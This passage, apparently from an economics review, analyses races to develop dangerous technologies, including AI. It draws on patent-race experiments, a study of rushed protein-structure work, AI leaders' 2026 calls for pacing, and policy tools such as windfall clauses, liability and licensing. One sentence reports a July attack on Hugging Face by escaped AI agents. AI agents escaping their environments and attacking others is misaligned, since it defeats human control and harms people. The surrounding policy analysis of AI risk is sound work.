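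These estimates are hard to interpret because no player was randomly assigned to start behind. A player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so a player's position largely reflected how much risk each of them had already taken.

Any recklessness among players who were losing could also have a simpler explanation. Only the winner faced the risk of disaster, so a player who expected to lose could collect an extra 1.4 points a round without risk. In a race where a disaster would hit everyone, a laggard has no such protection, because its own gamble could destroy it.

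Experiments on patent races address some of these problems, though they measure how much players invest rather than how much danger they accept. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* describes a laboratory experiment that varied whether players started ahead, behind or level. Players put in the most effort when tied, less when ahead and the least when behind. Those who started behind were also less likely to win. These results fit older theories in which players who fall behind become discouraged.

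Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) gives those theories less support. It tested a model by the economists Harris and Vickers in which two firms race through several stages to win a patent. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, but leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind. The race also did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

A laggard may invest less but still take bigger gambles, because it uses up effort even if it loses the race, whereas a gamble may do it no harm unless it goes wrong. In the contest experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the reward, although the effect varied with the rules and the players. These results make it plausible that laggards would be reckless, as they are in the formal models. But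 in the AI race and the two patent races, players couldn't endanger their rivals, so those races can't show whether the risk of a shared disaster would restrain a laggard.

### Scientists who fear being scooped

People may behave differently when they have more than £2 at stake. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish them first. Unlike the players in the online experiment, these scientists can gain by waiting, because a team that spends longer on a structure can make it more accurate, but another team may publish in the meantime.

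Scientists deposit their protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores them on objective measures of quality. One measure is the finest detail the experimental data can distinguish. Hill and Stein combined three such measures into one index. They examined 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind, and recorded how long each team took to deposit its structure after collecting the data. This period excludes the earliest part of a project, but it covers the time in which a worried team could hurry.

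To estimate how much a team stood to gain from solving each protein's structure, they also predicted how often other scientists would cite the result. They based the prediction on facts available before anyone had solved the structure, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations had about a 10 per cent chance of being in a race between teams, compared with 6 per cent for proteins at the 10th percentile.

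The table shows how much sooner scientists finished the more contested work, and how much lower its quality was. Quality is in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Time saved | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Promising and unpromising proteins | 2.5 months | 0.7 |
| The same, among one researcher's own projects | 1.5 months (not significant) | 0.5 |
| The same, less the difference found among scientists who compete less | 4 months | 0.4 |
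| Human and other proteins, counting only the effect attributed to competition | 2 months | 0.2 |

Larger proteins tend to have worse scores, so the loss of quality in the first row could arise because promising proteins are harder to solve. But allowing for size reduces the loss by only about a tenth. In the second row, Hill and Stein compare projects run by the same researcher, in case careless scientists choose the most promising proteins. Most of the loss of quality remains, though the time saved is then too small to distinguish from chance.

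The third row is based on structural-genomics groups, whose scientists have less reason to race. These are publicly funded teams whose task is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other scientists. They spent almost two months longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, while scientists in ordinary laboratories spent less time on the promising ones.

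Quality fell as proteins became more promising, and it fell further in the ordinary laboratories than in the publicly funded groups. Hill and Stein attribute the extra fall of 0.4 to competition. The true effect of competition is larger if the publicly funded groups also cared somewhat about being first.

The time scientists take is an unreliable measure of their care. The publicly funded groups deposited their protein structures after about 0.6 years on average, compared with 1.7 years for the other scientists, mainly because they rarely stopped to write a paper. Their structures were still better on average, partly because they tended to work on simpler proteins.

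The last row covers the weakest point in the evidence. When two teams actually worked on the same protein, they finished about five months sooner, but the quality of their work was hardly any lower. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the competition they fear, which a record of actual races measures poorly. They therefore compared human proteins with others, because human proteins attract more competition but do not appear to be more complex.

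This comparison implies a much larger effect of competition on both speed and quality than the record of actual races does. In that record, the effect on speed is about a twelfth as large, and the effect on quality almost disappears. A poor measure of competition should shrink both effects in roughly the same proportion, so it can't be the whole explanation. Human proteins may have lower scores partly for some other reason. The evidence that competition makes scientists hurry is stronger than the evidence on how much quality they lose by hurrying.

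Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, which avoids the problem of comparing different proteins. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some, chosen at random, that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and told the rest that probably nobody was. Those who imagined a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4 per cent lower, but their scores for repeating key experiments and running extra ones were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

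A larger version of the survey drew 8,237 replies from scientists in several fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology. When they imagined a rival, scientists in every field planned to spend less time on the work, and in almost every field they planned for lower quality. Scientists may not behave as they say they would, and they may be reluctant to admit to skipping checks. Fewer than one in ten of those contacted for the larger survey replied.

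The lower quality matters because designing a drug to fit a protein usually requires a structure with a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or finer (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). About 35 per cent of the structures from ordinary laboratories missed that standard. Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but usually by running a new experiment, which typically cost $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

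This harm resembles the waste in a patent race more than a shared disaster, because somebody can pay to fix it afterwards. Scientists who cut corners also put their rivals at little risk. They might wait longer if a hasty experiment could destroy every laboratory in the field, but a team that expected its rival to run it anyway would still have a reason to go first.

The study nevertheless supports the prediction, shared by patent-race and dangerous-race models, that a bigger prize attracts more competition and leaves less time for each project. Scientists without a rival have reason to spend more time on a more important project, and the publicly funded groups did. Scientists who feared losing the credit spent less time on more important projects, even though their mistakes on those projects mattered most.

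### What AI developers said in 2026

In January, Hassabis and Amodei, who both head AI companies, spoke in favour of a joint pause. Fudenberg and Koh take these remarks to suggest that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

The remarks fit a prisoner's dilemma just as well as a coordination game. At high enmity, both restaurant owners would advocate a joint delay, but each would still open if the other waited. To tell the two games apart, an interviewer would have had to ask each man whether he would keep his company waiting if its rivals had already stopped and could not see what it was doing.

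By September Amodei had moved from answering a hypothetical question to campaigning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he urged AI companies to develop capabilities more slowly so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, other leaders of American AI companies soon voiced support, including Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

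The value of companies' public support for a delay depends on what each would do if it expected the others to hold back. If each would hold back too, public statements could create that expectation, and a company that made one would have no reason to break its word. If each would gain by racing while the others held back, a company that meant to race would also have reason to voice support. Companies can voice support about as easily in either case, so we can't tell from their statements which situation they are in.

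The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that many people close to the work do not expect promises to be enough. Its signatories, who include more than 1,300 computer scientists according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace the most advanced AI. If the companies lacked only confidence, they could do without most of those tools. The signatories presumably expect that some company would cheat, or that honest companies could not prove their honesty.

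Some people doubt that the leaders' motive is safety. Critics including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. This concern has a basis in the models, where rivals that all slow down may earn more even if there is no danger, as firms in a cartel do.

The terms a company proposes are better evidence of its motive than its general support for slowing down. A rule that froze every developer at its present level would preserve the leader's advantage. In the two-firm model, by contrast, the pacing strategy makes the leader wait while the laggard catches up. A leader that proposed this strategy would be giving up a valuable lead, whereas a laggard might propose it just to catch up.

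Signing the White House Accord in September was a weaker commitment than pacing, because the Accord sets no limit on speed. A company could sign it whether it planned to wait or to race.

### Why would a company delay alone?

A company's decision to hold back a model is better evidence than a speech, because the company gives up revenue and perhaps falls behind its rivals. But it might delay only to protect itself, without giving any weight to the harm that others would suffer, since a faulty model could expose it to lawsuits, damage its reputation or disappoint its customers.

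The waiting rule shows when such private reasons are strong enough to delay deployment. Suppose the earlier company, with £1 billion to gain and a starting risk of 10 per cent, would gain nothing if its rival went first. It would then deploy at once unless a disaster would cost it more than about £4.2 billion. If a disaster would cost it only £1 billion, private reasons alone could not explain a delay.

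The answer changes if the company has found a particular fault and can repair it quickly. Suppose research lowers the risk 20 times as fast (*k* = 10 instead of 0.5) and a disaster would still cost the company only £1 billion. The company would then wait about seven weeks, until the risk had fallen to 2.6 per cent, even with the same rival close behind. A self-interested company would therefore pause for a few weeks after an accident or a failed test, so outsiders can infer little from such a pause about whether the company would hold back for everyone's safety.

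A delay of many months with no repair expected would be harder to explain this way. The company might think the present danger is very high, expect to lose little by coming second, or care about harm to others. It might also believe its rivals are further behind than outsiders think.

What the company stops doing also matters. If it postpones a release but keeps training stronger models internally, it gives up revenue but keeps its position in the race. It may even be building the kind of hidden lead that makes pacing fail. Stopping the training itself is a bigger sacrifice and is harder for outsiders to check.

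If several companies slow down at about the same time, they may be responding to the same event rather than to each other. The July attack on Hugging Face by escaped AI agents gave every developer the same reason to doubt its own test environments. Each might have slowed down even if it expected no rival to.

The order of events can help distinguish the two explanations. If companies are holding back in response to each other, a company should slow down after it learns that a rival has slowed down, and speed up again if the rival does. The players in the online race showed some of this behaviour, but they saw their rival's last move after every round, while an AI company may not learn for months that a rival has resumed training.

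## What would make waiting more attractive to rivals?

Rivals that would all like to wait may still race, because each gains by going first or expects the others to go first. Governments, and sometimes the rivals themselves, can take measures that change what each side gains or loses by waiting. Most of these measures help in some races and do harm in others.

### Sharing the winner's prize

A rival that loses little by coming second has less reason to hurry. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the Armstrong model, in which teams give up safety to get ahead.

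The winner gives away a share *t* of its prize. **Donation enmity**, *w*, is how bad it is for a company to see the prize go to those causes, as a fraction of how bad the disaster would be. A company with a donation enmity of 0.2 values a donated prize at 80 per cent of one it wins and keeps. If its enmity towards a rival is 0.5, it values a prize that the rival keeps at only 50 per cent. Donations therefore narrow the gap between winning and losing, and the companies race as though their enmity were

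*e*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *tw*).

The table shows the effect on two companies that know each other's capabilities, with enmity at 0.5, donation enmity at 0.2 and μ at 2. Winning and keeping the prize is worth 1 to a company, and a disaster is worth 0.

| Share of prize promised | Effective enmity | Chance of disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 13% | 0.67 |
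| 90% | 0.06 | 3% | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

The more the companies promise, the more each expects to gain, because the added safety is worth more to them than the money they give away. Bova and colleagues find that companies are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous. In this example, two companies gain by promising to donate the whole prize if their donation enmity is below 0.42. With five companies the limit rises to 0.67, so they might sign even if they would rather a rival kept the prize than have it go to the causes.

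This result depends on the companies caring about the causes. A company that doesn't care about them has a donation enmity of 1, and the formula leaves its enmity unchanged however much it promises. The promise shrinks its prize, but in this model the prize is also all it would lose in a disaster, so it has no new reason to choose safety over speed. The promise would make a selfish company more careful only if a disaster would also destroy something else it owned. Gan's laboratories do have something else to lose, so a smaller prize made them slow down.

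Bova and colleagues argue that companies would rarely want to leave the agreement after learning who was ahead. This is plausible in a close race, because the leader would otherwise have to take large risks to win. But in the example, a leader ahead by 0.5 or more can win in perfect safety without the agreement, and honouring a promise of the whole prize would reduce its payoff by a fifth. Of all possible pairs of companies, 56 per cent are at least that far apart. The winner might also become powerful enough to ignore a court.

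States can't easily give away a military advantage, but they can try to make losing the race less frightening. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) offers several views of how much a state would lose by coming second. One contributor, James Fearon, argues that even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because it could never be sure of destroying all the rival's weapons. A government that believed this would have lower enmity. In the earlier example of two tied states, a fall in enmity from 0.3 to 0.2 was enough to remove the temptation to deploy alone.

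Another contributor, Karl Mueller, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, whether or not it is true. Reassurance therefore has to convince the other side. That is difficult when a rival gives up nothing by promising good behaviour before it wins and may not be bound by the promise afterwards.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

A leader can also offer the laggard something in return for holding back. Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in their draft paper *The IAEA Solution* in which the leader offers technical knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not building weapons.

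In the paper's model, two states build up knowledge one discovery at a time. Each period, a state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1. In the main example, research leads to a discovery 40 per cent of the time, and it may also cause an accident, which costs each state 0.25 on average. An ordinary discovery earns a state 0.9 a period if only that state has it, or 0.45 if both do. Each advance beyond the leader's present knowledge has a one in ten chance of being decisive. A decisive discovery ends the race. The state that makes it gets 1 a period for ever, and the other loses 4 a period.

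Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to make the decisive discovery first, and the laggard keeps gaining knowledge without paying for research. Accidents also become rarer, because only the leader is experimenting and the laggard receives designs that the leader has already tested.

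In the example, both sides will keep the bargain only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. If the gap is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself, because it no longer fears losing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

The effect arises because ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard never gives up on its own. Even when it has no hope of winning, a period of research costs it 1.25, including its expected loss from accidents, for a 40 per cent chance of a discovery worth 0.45 a period for ever. That chance is worth 3.42 if each period's payoff counts 5 per cent less than the one before. If an ordinary discovery earned less than about 0.33 a period instead of 0.9, a laggard that was far enough behind would stop without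 any payment.

High stakes can help rivals agree to wait, although they usually make restraint harder. If losing the race reduced a rival's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the bargain whatever the gap between them, but the leader would never offer it because it would have too little to fear from a race.

Offering a laggard money to wait can work less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays cash, its lead grows until it no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this will race while it still can. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to resume racing, so the leader still has a reason to honour the deal. Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge works and cash fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is probably far off. In other cases only cash works. They also find that some bargains survive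 even when one side can't monitor the other.

The bargain removes the rival, but in the model the leader continues its research at full speed, and each period of research is as risky as before. A leader without competition might choose to be more careful, but Stafford and Trager did not model that choice. They note that for the most dangerous technologies, a total ban on research might be better for humanity than a bargain that suits the two rivals.

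Stafford and Trager compare the bargain with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated a treaty that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries objected that they would be giving up the bomb for nothing, and the final text obliged its signatories to share peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries now have the means to build nuclear weapons, and nine have built them. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history, since some countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but far enough away to value help with nuclear energy.

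The comparison is only suggestive, because the superpowers already had the weapon when they made the deal, whereas the leader in the model is still trying to make the decisive discovery. Many countries also relied on an ally's nuclear protection, which gave them another reason not to build their own weapons. The historian Dane Swango doubts that the United States saw the treaty as a trade. Technical help can also backfire. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also found that countries in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

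A similar trade in AI would require the two sides to agree on which knowledge the leader could safely share. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this is much harder than with nuclear technology, because military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. They propose an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would enforce technical standards to make military systems recognisable. If it worked, a laggard could give up military systems and still receive civilian ones.

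### Should anyone narrow the gap?

Governments can help a laggard by sharing research or hold it back with export controls and limits on academic exchange. The next table shows what happens in several of the models when the laggard moves closer to the leader.

| Race | Change in the gap | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities known, *e* = 0.5 | Lead falls from 0.4 to 0.2 | Disaster risk rises from 20% to 60% |
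| Stafford and colleagues, *e* = 0.16 | Laggard draws level | Disaster risk rises from 3.6% to 7.2% |
| Stafford and colleagues, *e* = 0.90 | Laggard draws level | Disaster risk falls from 44% to 7.2% |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hazard 0.7 | Lead falls from 0.15 to 0.05 | Leader becomes willing to wait |
| Stafford and Trager | Gap falls from three discoveries to two | Bargain becomes possible |
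| Stafford and Trager | Gap falls from two discoveries to one | Bargain breaks down |

Narrowing the gap between the leader and the laggard is a mistake in the Armstrong model, where the laggard cannot do harm after losing. It is useful if the laggard would otherwise gamble, or if the leader would refuse to wait for a rival so far behind.

A government rarely knows which of these races it is in, but the two errors may not be equally bad. In the example by Stafford and colleagues, helping a mild laggard catch up raises the risk of disaster by 3.6 percentage points, while leaving a hostile laggard behind keeps the risk 37 points higher than in a tied race. This is a reason to be wary of export controls against a hostile and fairly capable rival, although the difference could be smaller or reversed with other settings.

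Holding a laggard back can also raise its enmity, and it may respond in ways other than deploying early. Mueller and another contributor to the collection, Miles Brundage, warn that a state might attack first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. That belief could be enough to prompt an attack even if no AI could do this.

### Would fewer rivals be safer?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, finds that danger rises with the number of firms, and that enough firms would race even for an AI with a negative expected value. To see why, suppose the winner's AI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 30, and the winner gains 10 if there is no disaster. The expected payoff is −6 for the winner and −12 for each loser. Every firm would prefer that nobody built the AI, but if somebody is going to build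 it, each firm would rather be first.

The number of firms also determines whether more computing power makes the race safer. In the model, extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. They lower the risk of disaster once AGI arrives if there are few enough firms for it to be worth having, but raise the risk if there are more. Restricting access to chips could therefore make a small industry more dangerous. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

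In the same model, an extra competitor can help if it is a public AI project that puts safety first. Private firms in the model then have less to fear from a reckless winner, so they become more cautious too. The project would have to remain cautious even when it fell behind, which is when a government might be most tempted to hurry it.

In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, one of the three economists, Polborn (2025), found instead that two rivals can be the worst case and that adding more reduces recklessness. In his model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and more likely to win, but the chance of disaster depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses.

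A player keeps loosening its restrictions as long as the gain in its chance of winning outweighs the drop in the chance that everyone survives. The table below uses Polborn's formula and assumes that players' chances of winning are proportional to the strength of their technology. Each entry is the largest percentage fall in the chance of survival that a player would accept to make its technology 1 per cent stronger.

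| Number of rivals | *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.088 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.356 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.257 |

When enmity is low, two rivals are the most reckless, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals. But when enmity is above 0.5, three rivals are more reckless than two, so Polborn's claim that two are the most reckless holds only when losing is less than half as bad as a disaster.

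The two models reach different results mainly because an extra firm has a different effect in each. In Polborn's model, a firm that is no less careful than the others adds no danger of its own, while in the later model, an extra firm shifts the industry's resources from safety to speed. Like Polborn's firms, each AI developer can cause an accident, but a second careless developer also adds a second chance of one, which his model leaves out. His result is therefore weak support for encouraging more AI developers.

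Polborn also finds that the most reckless player alone determines how loose everyone's restrictions are. If that is right, a merger that removes a cautious company does little for safety, which depends more on which companies compete than on how many there are.

### Would slowing down protect the incumbents?

Fewer competitors and slower progress would suit the leading companies, so critics suspect that established firms support safety rules to keep newcomers out. Rules can have that effect even if nobody intends it. If complying with a safety rule costs £50 million a year, that is 0.5 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of £10 billion, but 50 per cent for a start-up with revenue of £100 million.

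Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that a company calling for common rules may be seeking relief from the pressure to match its rivals rather than showing restraint for the public's sake. A rule that a company supports for selfish reasons can still make the public safer.

Gan suggests treating agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. His common rule leaves companies free to compete for customers and moves computing power from research to customer services. Customers would get more service from today's models but would wait longer for better ones. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall. Companies could also use meetings about the pace of research to agree on prices, so Gan does not claim that exempting them from antitrust law would be harmless.

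A rule that applied only above a high level of capability would spare most start-ups. It could also make the leader wait while others catch up, as the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does. This would greatly weaken the objection, but more companies would then reach the frontier, which could be dangerous for the reasons that favour consolidation.

### Making haste expensive

Liability law can make a company pay for harm it causes others. Suppose the two tied states from the earlier example were companies, and a court made whichever one caused a disaster compensate the other in full. As before, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent if either deploys.

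| This company | Its rival | *e* = 0.3, no liability | *e* = 0.3, full liability | *e* = 0.2, no liability | *e* = 0.2, full liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waits | waits | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| deploys | waits | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| waits | deploys | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| deploys | deploys | −0.235 | −0.235 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

With enmity at 0.3, liability turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. With enmity at 0.2, each company does better by waiting whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other. Liability succeeds here where, on Tan's argument, a more terrible disaster would not, because compensation makes the harm depend on who caused it. (Tan also cites work by Growiec and Prettner, who found that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing it.)

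Compensation works only if the company can pay. If it could cover only a tenth of its rival's loss, the highest enmity at which both would wait would fall from 0.4 to 0.22. Similarly, if the lone developer had only £3 billion to lose, it would wait about three years instead of 4.8, and higher damages would not lengthen the wait. A laggard close to bankruptcy is the company most likely to gamble, but liability would affect it least because it has even less to lose.

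The largest AI disasters would cost far more than any developer owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a valuation of $300 billion for OpenAI, which has since risen. At Polborn's illustrative figure of $10 million per life, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Courts also have little power over rival governments.

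One way to make waiting more attractive is to make companies pay before any disaster happens, through compulsory insurance or a charge on speed. Based on Gan's figures, the charge would have to be roughly 2.7 per cent of a laboratory's expected value for each month it finished sooner, to make all three laboratories choose the pace of the common rule. For a laboratory worth $300 billion, that is about $8 billion a month. OpenAI's annual revenue at that valuation was about $4 billion, so a fine based on revenue would probably be too small to slow the race.

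Licensing avoids the need to set a price, because a regulator can forbid deployment until a company shows that its system is safe enough. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan reports that the group expects this to reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 40. The group reached that forecast by thinking through the scenario, without data from a real licensing system. A licence also doesn't bind developers outside the regulator's reach, and if one of them overtakes the licensed companies, the winner may be less careful.

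Governments can also reward caution by subsidising safety work. In the two-firm pacing example, neither firm would fund faster safety research alone. A subsidy covering a sixth of the cost would be enough for one firm to fund it, and both would benefit.

If safety research becomes more productive, racing companies may use up part of the gain by going faster. Gan considers what would happen if it became 25 per cent more productive. If the companies kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. A common rule that held them to the old pace would secure the full fall to 63 per cent.
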